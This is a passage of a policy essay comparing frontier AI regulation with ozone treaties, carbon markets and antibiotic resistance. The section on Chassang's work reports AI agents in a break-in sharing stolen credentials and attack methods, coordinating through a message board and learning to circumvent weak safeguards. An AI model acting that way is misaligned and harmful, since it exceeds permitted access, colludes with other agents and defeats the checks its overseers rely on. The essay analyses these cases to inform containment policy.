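This record supports the claim that requirements change behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect a legislature to set them at the social optimum. AI precautions might be easier to sustain politically than climate policy, because their cost would fall first on a few companies and most voters would not see it in their own bills. But that concentration could also make them harder to pass, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake can afford to lobby for years, whereas drivers who each lose a little from a fuel tax seldom organise against it.

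### How the Montreal Protocol worked

A more encouraging precedent is the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes how governments responded differently. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in 1978, and its production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Most European governments relied on voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

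That contrast is a reason to prefer mandates to promises, although American consumers had already halved their demand for aerosols before the ban. They could easily picture skin cancer, and giving up spray cans was little trouble. Few customers would give up a useful AI model as readily to avoid a danger they find hard to imagine.

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban and added other chemicals. Every country has since ratified the treaty (Banerjee, 2025, *World Ozone Day*), and it now covers about 100 substances.

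Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to national self-interest. American officials estimated that ozone depletion would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The benefits of controls exceeded the costs by so much that the United States would have gained even by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, influential analyses of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, suggested that the United States would lose by complying even if every other party complied too. The United States never ratified it.

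Frontier AI may be closer to ozone in this respect. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a firm with $200 billion at stake spent $690 million on precaution and left a risk of 0.5%. If a quarter of the harm would fall on the firm's own country, a government that cared only about its citizens would count $2.5 trillion of losses. It would require $3.2 billion of precaution, which would reduce the risk to 0.04%. Worldwide, the expected harm would fall from $50 billion to $4 billion, compared with $1 billion at the social optimum. A national law meant only to protect the country's own citizens could therefore remove most of the avoidable harm from that firm. The calculation leaves out foreign rivals, which might gain from the delay.

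#### Were substitutes ready before the treaty?

Sceptics reply that the Montreal Protocol was an easy case. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) emphasises that the few firms making the harmful chemicals already had substitutes. Sunstein, too, links American industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* calls this account "almost entirely wrong" and argues that the threat of deep cuts produced the substitutes.

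In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested the two accounts by comparing the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes with the number on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, patents on the substitutes were few and not increasing. The treaty then increased them by about 400% according to her main method and 135% according to another.

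Patents rose gradually after governments signed, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Patents also rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered, so public pressure is unlikely to explain the increase.

The sceptics are still partly right. Companies could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently, and chemists had known the main candidate molecules for decades. But nobody knew how well those molecules would work in many kinds of equipment, or whether they were safe, and the treaty gave companies a reason to find out.

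DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, shows how a rule can also change what a company wants. One of its executives told the Senate there was "no concrete evidence" of the danger, but DuPont later supported international controls. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected more profitable markets for substitutes and feared regulation at home. MIT Technology Review reports that DuPont says it spent $500 million developing substitutes. DuPont's self-interest did not make the treaty bad. AI developers that ask for regulation may likewise expect to profit from it, and the rule they want may still protect the public.

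Some early precautions in AI are also cheap, such as isolating test computers from the internet, and a binding rule could make developers take them consistently. A rule could also create demand for better safeguards, as the treaty did for new refrigerants. But researchers have no equivalent of Dugoua's 14 molecules for controlling a system far more capable than people. A deadline would encourage them to look for a method but wouldn't guarantee that they find one, so a law that relied on future inventions would have to specify what happens if nobody makes them.

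### Why risk is harder to regulate than emissions

A regulator can measure carbon emissions or calculate them from the fuel a company burns, and a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. A government can therefore charge one price per tonne and let each emitter find the cheapest way to cut. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work, and their developers may not know the difference before release.

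The small number of frontier AI developers makes them easier to regulate than carbon emitters. Economists like carbon prices partly because no regulator could write a suitable rule for every boiler and lorry. Inspectors could examine each frontier developer separately, so a single price has less of an advantage over direct rules. In this respect CFCs are a better guide than carbon, because their production was also concentrated, with DuPont alone making about half of America's supply in the mid-1980s.

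The number of developers may not stay small. According to the UK government paper, better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result each year. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it and modify its safeguards. A rule for frontier companies would therefore cover today's most capable models but would gradually stop covering those abilities as they spread to others.

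Timing matters even more. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a government that sets its carbon price too low this year can raise it next year before the total has changed much. An AI catastrophe might happen in days, leaving no time to correct the rule. Not every AI harm would be so sudden, and the break-ins of 2026 gave developers a warning while doing fairly little damage. But waiting for visible damage before tightening policy is much more dangerous when the first large loss could be the worst.

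Politicians may also be more willing to act on a danger they expect soon. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions today will go to people decades from now, whereas an official who believes forecasts of an AI disaster by 2030 has a personal reason to prevent it.

Developers also have more reason than carbon emitters to be careful without a law. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, burning a litre of petrol does about 23 cents of damage, spread over the whole world, so the driver bears almost none of it. A developer that caused a catastrophe could lose the entire company, and in the earlier example that prospect was enough to halve the risk. An unregulated developer would therefore be less careless than the climate analogy suggests, though it would still stop adding precautions too soon, as the analogy implies.

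The hardest difference to deal with is that estimates of the danger vary far more for AI than for carbon. Two large reviews of published estimates put the typical damage from a tonne of carbon between $103 and $165, depending on the review and on whether they report a median or a mean. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because forecasters define catastrophe differently. Relying on the wrong study might make a carbon tax too low by a third, but relying on the wrong forecast could make an AI rule hundreds of times too strict or too lenient.

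Governments have acted before a danger was certain. The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had attributed the hole to CFCs. But chemists in 1974 had described a specific reaction that others could test, and replacing spray cans cost little. The precedent supports inexpensive AI precautions more strongly than it supports a long halt to development.

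### Total effort, the weakest link and the best effort

In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources magazine article, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* applies the same classification to AI, though its examples differ somewhat from those in the table.

| What success depends on | Barrett's example | Closest case in AI |
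|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Limiting climate change | Reducing accidents across all developers |
| The weakest contributor | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping dangerous help from an attacker who can choose among models |
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a method that makes advanced models safe |

Accidents resemble emissions because small, independent risks roughly add up. If three developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 1.5%. A developer that reduces its risk to 0.1% lowers the total by about 0.4 percentage points, whatever the others do. Extra care at one company can make up for some carelessness at another, as a cut in one factory's emissions can offset an increase elsewhere.

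Unlike climate damage, the risk of misuse depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose that three equally capable models block 99%, 99% and 50% of requests for help with a biological weapon. An attacker who can use any of them will choose the third. If the two careful developers improve their filters to 99.9%, they spend more money and the attacker's chances stay the same. Only a requirement that covers the third developer reduces those chances. The average block rate and the most responsible company's record are therefore poor guides to safety against misuse.

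Smallpox eradication also depended on the weakest contributor, and it succeeded. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and one failure there could have kept the disease alive. But each country wanted to finish the job as long as all the others did, partly because everyone could then stop paying for a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The last careless AI developer has the opposite incentive, because as its rivals become stricter, it can attract the customers they turn away. Preventing misuse therefore requires every developer to take precautions, but each is tempted to leave them to others, as countries are with emissions cuts. Goodwill among most developers will not solve this problem.

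Research into making models safe is more like deflecting an asteroid than cutting emissions. Barrett argues that a single country would pay to deflect an asteroid because its own survival would justify the cost. A rich government might fund safety research for the same reason, without waiting for a treaty or making every company do the same work. Safety research therefore needs public money at least as much as it needs a mandate.

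The asteroid comparison fails once a safety method has been discovered, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, while a safety method protects people only if developers use it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, developers are again under competitive pressure to leave it out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes another difficulty, the "safety-capability paradox". Work that makes models more reliable or easier to understand can also make them more powerful, so a country may hesitate to share it with a rival.

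Barrett points out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a state can compel the companies within its borders to provide a public good, but no world government can compel states, so a treaty has to make compliance worthwhile for them. He considers even the successes on smallpox and ozone relatively easy. As long as a few countries host nearly all frontier developers, national law can do much more about AI than about the climate.

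### Tradable permits for computing power

Christoph proposes copying carbon markets directly. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by how much computing power they use and by signs of what the model might be able to do. It would cap the total computing power for such runs over a given period and issue permits that developers could trade. Random audits with escalating penalties would discourage cheating. If the regulator auctioned the permits, the revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

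The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, which would be lower if its safeguards were stronger. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and a permit for one unit costs $2 million. A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150 permits, costing $300 million. If better safeguards lowered the multiplier to 0.8, it would need 80 permits, costing $160 million. The developer would therefore gain from spending up to $140 million on those safeguards, even if no customer cared about them.

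A cap on total compute would address the race between developers as well as the externality. In Gan's model, developers required to do more safety research also did more capability research, and a cap would limit that increase. Developers would also not need to make a legally doubtful agreement to slow down.

The United States used tradable permits to meet its obligations under the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that conventional rules would need 32 staff and cost firms $300 million a year in paperwork, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. The permit system needed 4 staff and cost firms $2.4 million. Illegal imports were a problem, and free permits enriched existing producers, but the system shows that a permit market with few suppliers can be cheap to run.

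#### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Chemists can estimate how much ozone a kilogram of a CFC will destroy, but compute has no such fixed relation to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" because it is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to risk. The paper concludes that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead, as a compute permit would do.

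The relation between compute and capabilities also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves each year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow training that would require 32 times as much compute today. The regulator would have to halve the cap every year to hold capabilities steady. A carbon cap needs no such adjustment, because a tonne emitted in 2030 warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted now.

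Developers can also improve a model after its main training. The UK government paper lists better prompts, access to software tools and a small amount of further training on specialised data, all of which cost little compared with the original run. A training permit would not cover most of these methods or require anyone to test the finished model securely.

A permit scheme must also define which computing counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities could create loopholes, and that badly designed accounting could discourage responsible work. For example, if computing spent on safety training used up permits, a developer that did more of it would pay more. Christoph himself expects developers to try splitting large runs into pieces that fall below the threshold.

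The multiplier is meant to correct for compute's weaknesses as a measure of risk, but it makes the scheme depend on the direct measurement of risk that compute was supposed to replace. If the cap is 1,000 risk-weighted units and every developer starts with a multiplier of 1, developers can use 1,000 units of compute. If evaluators then cut all the multipliers to 0.5, developers can use 2,000. But if the safeguards actually reduce the risk per unit by only 20%, using all 2,000 raises total risk by 60%, while the regulator still records it as within the cap. A market cannot detect this error, because the price of a permit reflects demand for compute, not the accuracy of the evaluations.

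Permit trading has another drawback for misuse, where the developer with the weakest safeguards matters most. A company with poor safeguards could buy more permits and release its model. In a carbon market, buying more permits is harmless because someone else has to emit less. But an unsafe model is just as useful to an attacker when other developers have fewer permits.

#### What a defender can answer

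Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one part of a system that would also include evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He compares the multipliers to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because bank regulators can check their risk weights against a long record of unpaid loans, and there is no such record of AI catastrophes.

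Compute does have advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that it correlates with capabilities and risk, regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. It concludes that compute is the best available measure for an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. The European Union's AI Act already uses it this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may face extra duties, including evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the measure itself as the technology changes.

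This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models need testing, but a weaker one for trading compute permits. A filter that catches a harmless model makes its developer run some unnecessary tests, whereas a permit system lets the developer of a dangerous model pay to proceed if the danger is misjudged.

Capping the supply of hardware would avoid some of the accounting problems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would limit total production of AI computing hardware and robots, and auction tradable permits to build them. Splitting a training run into pieces would not evade such a limit. The paper also notes that companies would find it harder to avoid paying, because they would need the permits before building anything. But the rule would be much less targeted, since the same chips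 can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's software or test whether another model is safe.

Compute may be the right thing to count for purposes other than preventing catastrophe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market to encourage efficiency, sustainability and wider access to AI. The carbon analogy fits those goals much better, because electricity use tracks computing more closely than the chance of catastrophe does.

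### Which lessons carry over

Despite all these differences, frontier AI risk is still a negative externality, because that depends on who bears the harm, not on how quickly it arrives. Climate and ozone policy also provide evidence that binding requirements can change what companies do, even when the requirements are modest and the science is unfinished.

The case for a single market price relies on a unit of harm that a regulator can measure, which frontier AI lacks. Officials can use compute to decide which developers to inspect, but they then have to examine the particular model, its safeguards and how the company tests it. This is realistic because there are so few frontier developers.

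The Montreal Protocol offers the most useful pattern, which is to begin with binding steps that companies know how to take and tighten them as better methods appear. But governments have been slow to adopt such measures. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty. Carbon prices covered 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 and still cover less than a third. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even seat belts did not become compulsory in new American cars until 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and they expect society to have only a fraction of that time for AI. An AI law could save time by stating in advance which test results would trigger stricter requirements, so that each new step would not need new legislation.

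## What does the comparison with antibiotic resistance show, and where does it fail?

In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned publicly that careless use would breed bacteria the drug could not kill. Britain restricted the sale of penicillin two years later, a much faster response than any government's to warnings about CFCs or carbon. But in 1953 Parliament let farmers feed penicillin to healthy pigs, and resistant infections now kill more than a million people worldwide each year.

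Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolution of microbes that survive the drugs meant to kill them. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones that survive then multiply with less competition. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species. Every use of an antibiotic therefore makes the drug slightly less valuable to everyone else.

### The cost of one more prescription

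Suppose a course of antibiotics is worth $5 to someone with a mild infection, but lowers the drug's future value to each of ten million other people by a ten-thousandth of a cent. Each loss is too small to notice, but together they come to $10, twice what the patient gains. Economics Observatory's *The challenge of antimicrobial resistance* calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource ignore how their own use harms the others. It adds that use today makes the drug less effective for later patients.

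*Antibiotic Resistance, Drug Prices, and Entry* (Jia and Ma, 2025) models resistance as a future cost that grows with current use. In the model, competition between sellers lowers prices, so patients use more antibiotics and resistance rises. Health plans that ration the drugs reduce the damage.

The harm from resistance is already large. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) estimates that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if their infections had responded to drugs. The figure is 4.71 million if the comparison is with no infection at all. The study forecasts that the two figures will reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050. According to Shetty's *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) says resistance could kill a total of 39 million people by then. In the United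 States, resistant bacteria and fungi, together with the gut infection *C. difficile*, kill about 50,800 people a year, according to a 2026 Xinhua article on figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Jana (2026), in *Antimicrobial resistance as an economic externality*, applied a model of antibiotic use and resistance to European data and found that the best level of use is about 8.6% below today's. A corrective tax of about $0.775 per dose could help reduce use, provided that governments spend the revenue on diagnostic tests and on programmes that teach doctors to prescribe carefully. Someone who takes two doses a day for a week would pay about $11 more. Such a tax would probably change behaviour. Loughborough University's *Tax on antibiotics could help tackle threat of drug-resistance* describes a study of ten years of British pharmacy sales, which estimated that a 20%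 tax on all antibiotics would cut total use by 12.7%.

The recommended cut looks small beside an American estimate that close to half of antibiotic use outside hospitals is unnecessary or incorrect. But the cut is an average, and some patients need more antibiotics than they get. The size of the external cost is very uncertain. *How externalities impact an evaluation of strategies to prevent antimicrobial resistance*, a literature review, found only four models that tried to measure it. One, from 1989, put the unrecognised cost to American society at between $145 million and $14.5 billion a year. Governments restricted antibiotics long before anyone could estimate the cost of misuse to within a factor of a hundred, so similar uncertainty about AI is not by itself a reason to wait.

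### Fleming's warning and the first mandates

Stewart (2023) makes the fullest comparison between this history and AI in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for the research group AI Impacts. Doctors first saw penicillin-resistant infections during clinical trials in 1942. In his Nobel lecture three years later, Fleming predicted that people would one day buy penicillin in shops, take too little of it and make their microbes resistant. At the time, doctors mostly injected the drug in hospitals, and no company sold an oral version until 1951.

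The British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists about a law to control sales. The health minister told Parliament that their view was unanimous and that unrestricted sale would be a grave danger to public health. One member objected that controlling a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was "a novel step", but Parliament passed the Penicillin Act of 1947. In the United States, manufacturers had been adding penicillin to lipstick and toothpaste. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made antibiotics prescription-only by 1953, and one of its officials gave resistant strains as a reason.

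These laws are good evidence that legislators will sometimes restrict a popular and profitable product to prevent a harm that lies mostly in the future. But they had advantages that AI legislation lacks: the scientists agreed, Fleming was a national hero, and doctors lost nothing from a prescription rule.

Prescription laws also addressed only part of the problem, because they stopped people from treating themselves but did little about doctors who prescribed too readily. Fleming had worried about ignorant patients taking too small a dose at home. Yet within a few years of the war's end, most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections in hospitals, where doctors controlled the drug, resisted penicillin, while resistant strains were still rare outside. By the late 1960s, more than 80% were resistant both inside and outside hospitals. An AI law written around the misuse experts first imagined could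 fail similarly, for example by regulating what customers can ask a model but not the developer's own tests.

In 1949 researchers found by accident that antibiotics made livestock grow faster. The United States licensed feed containing them in 1951, and the British Parliament changed the law to allow it in 1953. Members knew about resistance, and one asked whether they had "all gone mad". In 1969 the Swann report, commissioned by the British government, concluded that antibiotics in feed were contributing to resistance and recommended a partial ban.

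Stewart leaves open whether Parliament misjudged the danger in 1953 or let short-term profit outweigh it. In either case, Parliament had accepted the externality argument in 1947 but made an exception as soon as a large industry stood to gain from one. AI developers could press for similar exceptions whenever a restricted capability proved profitable.

### Europe's ban and America's agreement

The European Union banned the antibiotic avoparcin as a growth promoter for livestock in 1997, four more drugs in 1999 and the rest from 2006. The United States instead persuaded drug companies to stop selling antibiotics for that purpose.

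Denmark had banned avoparcin two years before the rest of the EU, and its results are among the clearest. Avoparcin is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals use against dangerous infections. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that the vancomycin-resistant share of one common gut bacterium from Danish chickens had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock also fell by about half between 1994 and 2001. Not all of that second decline was due to the law, because Danish farmers' organisations gave up most of the remaining growth promoters before the EU required it. The change also meant that farmers had to treat more piglets for diarrhoea.

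In 1977 the US FDA proposed binding restrictions on penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed, but it never acted on the proposals and withdrew them in 2011, according to Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis of official data by a group that campaigns against intensive farming. In 2013 the agency issued Guidance 213, which asked drug companies to remove growth promotion from the approved uses of antibiotics that matter in human medicine. The companies agreed, and the change took effect in January 2017.

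Sales of these drugs for livestock fell by a third between 2016 and 2017 and then stayed roughly level for years. In 2023 they were 37% below their 2015 peak (FDA (2024)). They rose by 16% in 2024, to 27% below the peak. From 2016 to 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, but rose by 14% for turkeys.

An agreement therefore achieved in about three years what a proposed rule had failed to achieve in thirty-four. It was voluntary only for the few manufacturers that agreed to it. Once they removed growth promotion from a drug's approved uses, any farmer in the country who put the drug in feed for that purpose broke the law. The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 also began with a handful of firms, but it creates no duty that anyone can enforce.

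The American agreement was also easy for the companies to accept, because they could keep selling the same drugs to prevent disease. Regulators can't easily tell whether a farmer is promoting growth or preventing disease when the same powder goes into the same feed. In June 2026 more than 60 organisations petitioned the FDA to withdraw its approval for preventive use as well (Wallace (2026), in *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use*). The European ban originally had the same gap, and the EU restricted routine preventive use only in 2022. A rule's scope may matter as much as whether it began as a ban or an agreement. An AI rule could be as easy to get around if it forbids developers to pursue one purpose but allows the same work under another description.

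British farmers have gone well beyond the ban on growth promoters. FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) reports that antibiotic sales for animals in the United Kingdom are 56% below their 2014 level. Much of that reduction came through targets the industry set for itself while the government published sales figures every year. This is evidence for self-regulation in a sector where anyone can see whether total sales are falling, but no comparable number exists for the risk from an AI model.

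### Stewart's comparison with AI

Stewart compares resistance in the 1940s with AI risk on five features.

| Feature | Antibiotic resistance in the 1940s | Advanced AI, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fleming's warning came at least 20 years before the problem became urgent | People had been organising around the risk since at least 2006 |
| Novelty | New to medicine, because the danger fell on the public and not on the patient | Newer still, since nobody could study a superhuman system in a laboratory |
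| Scientific concern | The experts whom the British government consulted were unanimous | 18% of machine-learning experts in a 2022 survey thought alignment an unreal or unimportant problem |
| Complexity of prediction | Several fairly easy steps, based on natural selection | More steps, based on less established theory |
| Feedback | Fast in the laboratory and slow outside it, but usable | Dependent on how quickly AI develops |

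The survey only weakly supports the contrast in scientific concern. If 18% thought the problem unreal or unimportant, most of the others gave it at least some weight, and nobody surveyed bacteriologists in the 1940s for comparison. The July 2026 statement by more than 1,200 AI workers also suggests that concern among AI researchers has grown since the survey.

Feedback is the most important of the five for designing a law. Britain allowed penicillin in feed and took 16 years to reconsider, and Stewart argues that this was fast enough because resistance developed slowly. Luck also helped, since chemists through the 1950s found new antibiotics faster than bacteria became resistant to the old ones, and doctors could usually switch to another drug. That success made people complacent, and research on resistance declined until the discoveries slowed in the late 1960s. AI developers have no comparable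 series of new safeguards if the present ones fail.

Stewart draws only tentative lessons, including that famous scientists can sometimes persuade legislators and that financial incentives can later undo a good decision. One case cannot establish how often either happens, but it does show that governments can regulate a danger before it has done most of its damage.

### Insecure experiments and drugs held in reserve

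A newer use of the analogy concerns what AI systems might learn from the defences they meet. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) is mainly about whether a population of AI agents that trade with one another will keep serving human interests. Chassang, an economist at Princeton, then suggests borrowing ideas from the management of bacteria.

A dose of antibiotic too weak to kill ordinary bacteria still gives resistant ones an advantage. Similarly, Chassang argues, an uncontained agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can learn to get around them. What it learns can then spread to other agents through files, prompts and code, much as bacteria exchange small rings of DNA. Laboratories that experiment on agents under weak security therefore "generate a negative externality on the rest of us".

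The main evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. During the break-in, agents set up a message board where they shared stolen credentials and methods of attack. About ten hours later, an agent from a separate test run found the board. It adopted an earlier agent's notes, including a mistaken belief about how the test was scored, and began to direct hundreds of other agents. Text spread between the agents, but Chassang notes that the published accounts do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself.

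Text is much easier to control than bacteria. A developer can delete a message board, and an agent that keeps no files retains nothing from a task after it ends. The danger would last longer if the text reached other systems or became training data for later models. So far the harm to outsiders has come mainly from the break-ins themselves, and the spread of bad habits between laboratories is a plausible further harm. Both are reasons to isolate test systems properly, and isolation costs the same whichever turns out to matter more.

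Chassang also wants oversight of experiments that deliberately train agents to defeat safeguards. Microbiologists breed resistant bacteria on purpose to learn how resistance arises, under containment rules that get stricter as the danger increases. AI laboratories could likewise register their riskiest experiments with an independent body, which would set requirements for containment, record-keeping and incident reports. One part of the biological model, control through funding, would not transfer well. A US policy in force since July 2026 prohibits federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Withholding government money would have little effect on AI companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so an AI rule would have to apply to the experiments themselves.

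The WHO classifies some antibiotics as "reserve" drugs, which doctors should use only when others are inadequate, so that bacteria have few chances to adapt to them. Chassang proposes a similar reserve for AI. If developers kept their strongest models out of general use, weaker agents would have no chance to adapt to those models, and developers could use them to monitor and stop the weaker agents.

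The doctor who decides whether a hospital patient needs a reserve drug does not work for the drug's manufacturer, but an AI developer that holds back a model decides for itself who may use it. The break-ins during testing also showed that an unreleased model can still do harm. The proposal would therefore protect the public only if the developer guarded the model well and someone independent controlled access, and a law would have to specify both precautions.

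Chassang himself notes a deeper limit of the analogy. Unlike bacteria, which do not plan, an AI agent may reason about how its overseers will respond. He therefore adds a comparison with insurgents, who hide among a larger population, and suggests training ordinary agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in others.

### Gradual harm and many users

Resistance grows over years and laboratories can measure it, but people have still found it hard to count. More than one in four countries cannot test for resistance in all the bacteria that the WHO monitors, even in their best laboratory. A study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries found that resistance explained a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than earlier models had estimated (Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*). Forecasts have also changed a lot. A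 2014 review popularised a forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times the 1.91 million that the burden study now attributes to resistance in that year.

As with carbon, a government that finds it has underestimated resistance can still tighten its rules. But governments have not acted vigorously, even though the harm is slow and well understood. Nearly every country has a plan against resistance, and according to Shetty only 42 have funded theirs. This suggests that good evidence may not be enough to make governments act on AI. It is also a reason to prefer duties that companies must pay to meet, since those do not depend on governments deciding each year to fund a plan.

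Most of the harm from antibiotics comes from millions of doctors, patients and farmers who each do a tiny amount of damage, and the manufacturer of a pure and effective drug has done nothing careless. In frontier AI, as with CFCs, a few producers make the most important decisions. Guidance 213, which worked through the manufacturers, is therefore a closer model for AI than the Penicillin Act.

#### When restriction does harm

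Antibiotics also protect people who do not take them, because a patient who recovers stops infecting others. Suppose treating somebody with tuberculosis spares other people $2,000 of illness and does $100 of harm through resistance. A tax based on resistance alone would add $100 to the price, but the net effect on other people justifies a $1,900 subsidy. Treating a cold, which antibiotics cannot cure, would do the same $100 of harm with no benefit. A uniform tax discourages both treatments equally. This is why diagnostic tests and prescriptions are useful, and probably why Jana makes the tax depend on what governments do with the revenue.

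Too little treatment currently kills more people than resistance does. According to the burden study, better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the 39 million that the WHO fears from resistance. The 92 million include people who would die of infections that existing drugs can cure.

Some precautions in AI raise the same difficulty. A filter that blocks all detailed questions about viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also hinders a researcher developing a vaccine, and people who never use the model bear part of that loss. A regulator that counted only prevented attacks would make the filter too strict. This difficulty does not arise with precautions such as isolating a test computer or protecting a model's files from theft, which take nothing useful away from the public.

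#### A stock that use depletes

In *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance*, Weldon, Liddell and Outterson treat the effectiveness of antibiotics as a limited, shared resource that declines with use. An economist can then ask how quickly to use it, as with a mine or a fishery. Randad, Korinek and colleagues were able to estimate the external cost of antibiotics at about $1,500 per kilogram in a well-documented case of farm use.

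Unlike an antibiotic, an AI model is as useful after a million harmless questions as it was before, and those questions add almost nothing to the danger. A charge per use would therefore fall mainly on harmless activity and miss a badly secured test altogether.

A few AI safety measures do become less effective with use, like antibiotics. If questions from a secret safety test leak into a model's training data, the model can pass without being any safer. Attackers who can probe a filter as often as they like will eventually find some of its gaps. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep some tests unpublished, as doctors keep some drugs in reserve, and to replace those tests regularly.

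### Paying for medicines that should stay on the shelf

The better a new antibiotic is, the less of it doctors should use, which is a problem for the company that develops it. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and only 5,000 patients a year should receive it. Over ten years the company would have to charge each patient $20,000 to recover its costs. It could earn the same amount by selling to 500,000 patients a year at $200 each, but bacteria would then become resistant to the drug. In 2019 the American company Achaogen went bankrupt less than a year after the FDA approved its new antibiotic.

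*The need for complementary national incentives for novel antimicrobials*, by the European drug industry's association, EFPIA, faults payment systems that reward volume while doctors try to limit use. The industry would profit from the remedy it recommends, but the arithmetic is sound. Since 2022 Britain has tried paying a fixed yearly fee for access to certain antibiotics, regardless of how many patients receive them. In the United States, a bill called the PASTEUR Act would provide $6 billion for a similar scheme. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Market Failure* (2026) reported in June that members of Congress had been introducing the bill since 2020 without getting a floor vote, and warned that such payments work only if enough countries contribute.

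Research into AI safety has a related problem, since customers pay little for methods that mainly protect strangers. A company could patent such a method and charge its rivals to use it, but the most careless rivals would be the least likely to pay. As with antibiotics, the solution is to separate the reward for the discovery from sales. With safety methods, however, the aim is for everyone to use the discovery as soon as possible, so the developer should have to publish it to receive the reward, unless publication would help attackers.

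Governments can offer fixed rewards for new antibiotics because a clinical trial shows whether the drug works. No equivalent trial exists for methods meant to control AI systems more capable than any that exist now, so a large prize might go to a technique that passes current tests but fails on later models. Fixed rewards would suit narrower goals that evaluators can check, such as security against theft or filters that withstand a set number of expert attacks. Grants to several competing approaches are probably safer for the harder problem of controlling more capable systems, even though most of those approaches will fail.

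Money is also scarcer in antibiotics than in AI. Achaogen was a small company with one main product, whereas the leading AI developers can afford large safety teams and already employ them. A subsidy to these developers might only replace what they would have spent anyway. Public money would add more if it funded work that no customer pays for and independent researchers, who would also need access to models. A levy on AI developers could raise this money, as a tax on farm antibiotics could for drug development or farm hygiene. *Taxation of veterinary antibiotics to reduce antimicrobial resistance* calculates that a 50% tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year worldwide.

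New inventions would solve only part of either problem. The burden study estimates that new drugs against the hardest-to-treat group of bacteria could prevent 11.1 million deaths by 2050, while better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million. Similarly, a research grant would not have made AI developers isolate their test computers properly in 2026.

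## Could liability and insurance do the work of mandatory precautions?

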